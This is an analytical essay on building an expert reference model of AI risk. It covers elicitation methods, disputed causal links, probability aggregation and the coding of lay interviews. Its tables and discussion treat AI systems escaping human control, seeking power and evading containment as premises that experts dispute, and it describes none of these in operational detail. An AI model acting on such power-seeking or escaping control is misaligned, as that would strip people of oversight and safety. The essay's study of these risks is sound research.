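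Disagreements about what counts as a good argument are even harder to put on a causal map. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks debates about AI risk into premises and sorts them by type, such as causal claims, definitions and forecasts. In one debate, a skeptic dismisses the case for catastrophe as untestable speculation, while his opponent describes how an AI system could escape human control. The paper traces their different forecasts to two underlying disputes, over whether the escape story is coherent and whether such arguments have any testable content. A causal map could show the first as a disputed link, but the second is not about what causes what.

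A shared map can still help opponents reach a decision. The developers of the 2023 model cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations supported the same plan. But as with the shared support for transparency about AI, agreement on a plan doesn't show that the organisations came to share a causal model.

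## Building a reference model that marks what is disputed

Researchers who use the mental-models method build the expert model from interviews with experts or from published work. Wood and colleagues interviewed members of the US Army Corps of Engineers about flood preparedness, while Zaksek and colleagues reviewed the literature on wildfires. *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors of people exposed to diesel exhaust* also used a literature review. The reviews, forecasts and joint statements already described provide enough material to draft an expert model of AI risk in the same way. That model has to show which of its parts experts dispute, which a model of radon does not have to do.

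### What goes into the model

Each entry in the draft below has one of four statuses. "Accepted by nearly all" means people on both sides rely on the entry and no critic in these cases clearly rejects it. "Size disputed" means both sides agree that the influence exists and on its direction, but not on its strength. "Direction disputed" means some experts think a factor makes things safer and others think it makes them more dangerous. "Existence disputed" means some experts would leave the arrow out.

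| Node or link | Status | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems outperform people at many important tasks | Accepted by nearly all | Skeptics and concerned experts both gave "powerful AI" by 2100 about 90% |
| AI systems may have aims that nobody intended | Accepted by nearly all | Joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors |
| Giving AI systems more power increases the harm they can do | Accepted by nearly all | Same joint statement, on keeping AI away from critical systems |
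| Faster progress leaves less time to adapt, which raises the risk | Size disputed | Optimists and pessimists on the expert panel; Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects anyway |
| Human defences make disempowerment less likely | Size disputed | Carlsmith gave disempowerment 40%, superforecasters 5% |
| Warning accidents lead to better safeguards | Size disputed | Carlsmith and Soares on COVID-19 and nuclear accidents |
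| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Size disputed, partly over values | Carlsmith gave it 95%, superforecasters 40% |
| Greater capability affects how well people control AI | Direction disputed | Wallace links capability to control; *AI 2027* expects controls to fail |
| Competition among many AI systems affects disempowerment | Direction disputed | A safeguard for Aschenbrenner; a route to "loss of control" in MTAIR |
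| Misaligned aims lead AI systems to seek power | Existence disputed | Garfinkel and Thorstad doubt Carlsmith's link |
| Automated AI research leads to superintelligence | Existence disputed | *AI 2027* against *AI as Normal Technology* |

Some of these statuses are judgement calls. The entry for the link to power-seeking is in the last group because Garfinkel objected to the link itself, arguing that misaligned behaviour of some kind is poor evidence of power-seeking. The 15% he gave Carlsmith's alignment premise would not have been enough, because it could also mean that he accepts the link and thinks it weak.

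"Nearly all" refers only to the experts in these cases, who are not a representative sample. The 90% figure comes from research that includes a collaboration with 22 participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). A bigger sample would not necessarily make the model better. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan recommends choosing experts who cover all the major perspectives in a field, rather than a statistically representative group. One expert with an unusual view may be right and all the others wrong (US Climate Change Science Program, *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty*, draft chapter, 2008). An arrow's status should therefore not depend on a vote, and one well-argued objection can be enough to mark it as disputed.

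Morgan also warns that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. In the table, this applies most to defences and warnings, which depend on what governments and companies do. Experts may know how past governments responded to accidents and still predict poorly how future ones will respond to AI.

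### Ranges, dots and averages

For each disputed entry, the model has to show what the experts think, and words such as "likely" are too vague for this. In 1997 Morgan asked members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency what probabilities they attached to "likely" and "not likely" when judging whether a chemical causes cancer (*Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, Morgan 2003). The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of 10,000, and some members used "likely" for probabilities that others called "not likely".

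A range is the simplest numerical alternative. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* similarly allows experts to give upper and lower bounds on a probability instead of a single figure. However, a range across several experts can depend heavily on one person. Eleven of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave a number for alignment difficulty, and their answers range from 0.1% to 95%. Without Thorstad's answer, the range would be 15% to 95%.

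Showing one dot per expert avoids this problem, because readers can see both the cluster and the outlier. Morgan and David Keith went further in a study published in 1995, for which they interviewed climate experts and plotted each expert's own uncertainty separately. One plot shows climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Each expert has a horizontal line from the lowest to the highest value they considered possible, with a box around the middle half of the probability.

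All but one of the experts largely agreed about climate sensitivity, which scientists had already discussed widely. They disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, so agreement about the well-known number was a poor guide to agreement about the other. The same could easily happen with AI, where experts have argued for much longer about when powerful systems will arrive than about, say, how competing systems would affect one another.

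In a 2001 study, Morgan and two colleagues asked forest experts how a doubling of carbon dioxide would change the amount of plant matter and soil carbon in forests. For some forests, the experts disagreed even on whether the amount would rise or fall. Disputes over the direction of an effect therefore occur outside AI too, and they do not show that a field has no experts.

Keith's 1996 paper, *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, examines when it is justified to replace a set of estimates, such as these dots, with their average. Citing that paper, CCSP advises analysts to work out the implications of each expert's view separately if the experts disagree, so that decision-makers can see whether the differences matter. Morgan adds that if experts have very different models of how something works, the average may not represent what any of them thinks. For example, if half of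 a panel put the chance of disempowerment after a major AI disaster at 5%, because they trust human defences, and the other half put it at 40%, nobody on the panel would have a reason for the average, 22.5%.

*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold for River Rehabilitation* similarly treats large differences between experts as possible evidence of different schools of thought, and recommends analysing each school separately.

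A single expert can also be unsure which causal model is right. In a study of formaldehyde and cancer, John Evans and colleagues handled this with probability trees, in which health experts judged how likely each of several biological models was to be correct. An AI expert could likewise give a 30% chance to a model in which misaligned systems tend to seek power, and 70% to one in which they don't. If the risk is 20% in the first model and 0.1% in the second, her total is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or about 6%. Reporting only the total would hide that almost all of it depends on whether the causal model should include an arrow from misalignment to power-seeking.

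### Separating evidence from ignorance

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Andrew Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides have no star, so at most four do, and he calls this 4/6 Plausibility. If you assumed that the hidden sides were like the visible ones, you would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

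Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of AI risk with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. He calculates probability as C ÷ (C + N), which ignores I, so two experts can both say 25% even if one is much more ignorant than the other.

| C, N and I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
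|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert in the top row thinks she has all the relevant evidence, and that it is three to one against a catastrophe. The other expert has almost no evidence either way. More research might change his estimate completely, but should hardly affect hers.

Lohn also shows how two groups could agree on the evidence for catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250. In his example, "skeptics" put the risk at 0.1% and a "concerned" group puts it at 25%. The skeptics' numbers could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know.

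This is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn expects that real skeptics and concerned experts have different Beliefs, based on the reasons they have given. Concerned experts were influenced by cases in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one extinct, while skeptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. Concerned experts were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. That could mean the two groups handled ignorance differently, but nobody had asked the questions needed to measure it. Lohn would also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

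Those questions would suit a reference model well, because the answers show whether an expert has rejected a link or knows little about it. The calculations are less useful. Lohn's formula would turn a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99], into a probability of 100%. One could instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, but that would raise the probability for the nearly ignorant expert in the table from 25% to about 50%.

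Combining experts makes the result depend even more on the analyst's choices. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, Lohn calculates a combined Belief of 32%, which is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule he uses for conflicting evidence. These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts often read the same papers. Lohn describes another method for experts whose evidence overlaps, and acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming to have several methods that give different answers. A reference model can avoid the problem by showing the three numbers for each expert without combining them.

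Some specialists object to measuring uncertainty about a probability at all. CCSP argues that a probability already expresses uncertainty, and that people who put a range around it usually imagine there is a "true" probability to be found. It allows an exception when a well-informed expert and a poorly informed one both say 30%, because a range can then show how much more confident the first is, or how likely new information is to change each estimate. This is close to Lohn's example, so the two positions are compatible if the model uses ignorance only to show how firmly an expert holds a number.

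Researchers also disagree about whether probabilities can represent everything experts know. Millner, Calel and colleagues question whether they can in climate research, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty?* Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, instead worries that people often appeal to "deep uncertainty" to avoid giving numbers, which makes it difficult to carry uncertainty through a chain of reasoning.

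Carlsmith's six-step argument shows why Cooke's point matters. If an expert gave [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] for each of six independent steps, the Plausibility of all six would be 0.997⁶, or 98%, while the Belief would be practically zero. A range from zero to 98% reflects the expert's ignorance, but it is useless for comparing policies. Researchers who want to calculate a total will still need ordinary conditional probabilities, with the measure of ignorance recorded beside each one.

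### A simulation with one structure

In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Froolow explored what follows if everyone accepts the same steps but disputes the numbers. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow largely based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that someone would invent advanced AI and separated catastrophes people cause deliberately from those an uncontrolled system causes.

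The simulation then built 5,000 chains. For each step in a chain, it picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the chain's answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this method in 2018 to study why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

Without this random mixing, the survey answers implied a risk of 18.7%. With it, the risk was below 3% in about half of the simulated chains and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, calculated as the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives very low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does.

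Low overall probabilities are common because a high estimate for one step can't make up for a very low estimate for another. Four steps at 60% multiply to 13%. If a fifth step is 10%, the total drops to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it. The effect occurs in any chain where people disagree widely about each step, and it persisted when Froolow reduced the number of steps to four.

This doesn't mean that the risk is 1.6%. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29%, depending on facts nobody yet knows. Her probability of catastrophe is 15%, the ordinary average, even though one of the two possibilities is fairly safe. Readers of Froolow's essay debated whether the geometric mean was appropriate. One thought it was usually a good way to combine forecasts from equally well-informed people, while another asked what would justify using it across possible worlds.

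Randomly mixing answers also creates chains that nobody believes. Suppose there are only two steps. Ana gives them 90% and 10%, and Ben gives them 10% and 90%, so both put the total at 9%. Half the time, a simulation that picks each answer separately will combine their two high answers and get 81%, or their two low ones and get 1%. A reference model should keep each expert's answers together.

Froolow acknowledges that the method fails if the steps are correlated, for instance if the kind of AI that arrives also affects how easy it is to align. The model also assumes that only one advanced AI system matters, and that the survey's respondents are a reasonable guide to the real risk. All the chains have the same steps, so the simulation can't represent someone who thinks an important cause is missing.

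The simulation is still useful for deciding which disputed numbers to investigate first. Self-described experts gave about a three-in-four chance that people could not contain a misbehaving system, while other respondents gave roughly even odds. That gap accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. Froolow concluded that, for catastrophes caused by an uncontrolled AI system, learning more about containment would best distinguish high-risk worlds from low-risk ones. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about the later steps. The entry on human defences therefore deserves more detail than most, such as separate nodes for computer security, control of computing power and the ability to shut systems down.

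### Scoring what lay people say

A researcher could use the table to code interviews with four rules:

- Give credit if the person mentions an accepted node or link, including one whose size experts dispute.
- Record an error only if the person contradicts an accepted node or link.
- Do not record an error for a probability inside the experts' range.
- Use a separate code, "takes a position", if the person accepts or rejects a link whose existence experts dispute, or chooses a side on its direction.

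Nadia, an invented respondent, answers the question "How might AI affect the world in the long run?" this way: "It's going to beat us at most jobs. Companies will let it run everything, so when it goes wrong, people will get hurt. There's maybe a one in ten chance of something we never recover from. But it doesn't want anything, so it won't try to take over."

Peter says, "Once it can write its own upgrades, it'll leave us far behind, and that'll probably end badly. A big accident might help, because governments would clamp down. I don't mind it running the power grid, though. That's not a weapon, so it couldn't hurt anyone."

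| Statement | Code |
|---|---|
| Nadia: AI will beat people at most jobs | Credit |
| Nadia: letting AI run everything means people get hurt | Credit |
| Nadia: one in ten chance of no recovery | Inside the range, no error |
| Nadia: AI doesn't want anything and won't try to take over | Takes a position: rejects the link to power-seeking |
| Peter: AI that upgrades itself will leave people far behind | Takes a position: accepts the link to superintelligence |
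| Peter: it will "probably" end badly | Ask for a number |
| Peter: an accident would make governments clamp down | Credit |
| Peter: AI running the power grid couldn't hurt anyone | Error: contradicts the link from power to harm |

If the researcher had used Carlsmith's premises as the expert model, Nadia's last statement would have counted as an error. Using Narayanan and Kapoor's account instead would have made Peter's first statement an error. In the marked model, both statements are positions in an expert dispute, but Peter's mistake about the power grid still counts as an error. A message for people like Peter could explain how software that controls electricity can cause harm, without telling them whether to expect superintelligence.

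Researchers should still report these positions, because beliefs about causes can affect which policies people support. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites a study in which people's beliefs about the cause of climate change predicted which measures they preferred. Similarly, people who think AI systems could seek power may want different laws from people who worry only about careless companies.

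The rules also need to cover omissions. If someone leaves out an accepted entry, the interviewer should ask a follow-up question before recording a gap in their account. For example, Nadia says AI might "go wrong" but doesn't say whether she means unintended aims or ordinary faults. If someone never mentions a disputed link, the researcher should record no position.

An interviewee's probability will rarely count as an error under this system. Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall probabilities from below 0.001% to above 77%, so nearly any figure falls inside the range. The researcher could narrow the range by dropping the most extreme experts, but those experts' own estimates would then be errors under a model meant to represent them. It makes more sense to judge lay people's understanding by the causal links they describe, because their probabilities are weak evidence of it.

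To test the scoring system, the researcher could code interviews with skeptics and concerned experts using the same rules as for lay people. If one group consistently made more "errors" than the other, some entries marked as accepted would probably need a different status.

### Problems with a single diagram

Experts may agree on a node only because its name is vague. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* distinguishes three common concepts of advanced AI. AGI and Carlsmith's APS systems must have certain abilities, while transformative AI is defined only by its effect on the world, such as very rapid economic growth or great destruction. Two experts who both accept a node called "powerful AI" might therefore mean different systems.

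The first three entries in the table are broad, so agreement on them is little evidence of whether experts share a detailed causal model. But broad entries are useful for finding lay people's mistakes, because lay people often reason at this level too and can still be wrong, as Peter is about the power grid.

Printing a disputed arrow might also make it seem more credible than it is. There is good evidence that irrelevant numbers influence people's estimates, though arrows have been studied less. *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw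 it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Seeing a diagram or expert estimate could influence interviewees' answers, so they should answer open questions first. Researchers can keep the full model for coding those answers. If they later use it to write a message for the public, they could draw disputed arrows as dashed lines and give each side's reason beside them. The drawing would still influence people somewhat, but leaving out every disputed arrow would also mislead them by implying that experts had ruled those causes out.

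The hardest problem is that one diagram can contain two incompatible models without showing it. The table has four links whose direction or existence is disputed. If each dispute had only two possible answers, the model would have 2⁴, or 16, versions, and most might not match any expert's view. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about a "hodgepodge" applies to such mixtures of views.

One solution is to store each expert's version separately and use the combined diagram as an index to them. A reader could then select Carlsmith, or Narayanan and Kapoor, and see only the arrows and numbers they accept. Hadi Dowlatabadi, Morgan and their colleagues built similar software for climate, a model made of nested influence diagrams that Morgan described in 2003. Users could open any part, read the assumptions behind it and replace the values with their own. In a model of AI risk, they would also need to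 be able to replace the arrows.

### Having both sides draw the model

The draft above relies mostly on experts responding to someone else's questions or premises. None of the cases it uses had a balanced group of skeptics and concerned experts independently draw complete causal diagrams. *Conditional Trees* came closest, but it included few skeptics and didn't require anyone to draw the links between all the factors.

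Morgan describes a card-sorting exercise that would suit such a study. He and his colleagues prepare cards that each name a factor, and include blank ones so that experts can add, change or combine factors. Each expert sorts the cards first by how strongly the factors influence the outcome, and then by how much they add to the uncertainty about it. An AI expert might put human defences near the top both times. Another who thinks defences matter just as much, but is sure they will work, might put them near the bottom the second time.

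The researchers could begin with only blank cards, to avoid steering people towards an existing model. Skeptics and concerned experts would write down their own factors, arrange them and draw arrows between them, without seeing anyone else's work. Each participant could then respond to the other side's cards.

It would help to have someone at the interviews who knows the opposing literature. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the research and can point out work that conflicts with an expert's answer. Sometimes the expert has forgotten that work and changes the answer, but more often the expert knows it and explains why they don't trust it. In an AI study, these replies would help separate gaps in knowledge from real disagreements about what causes what.
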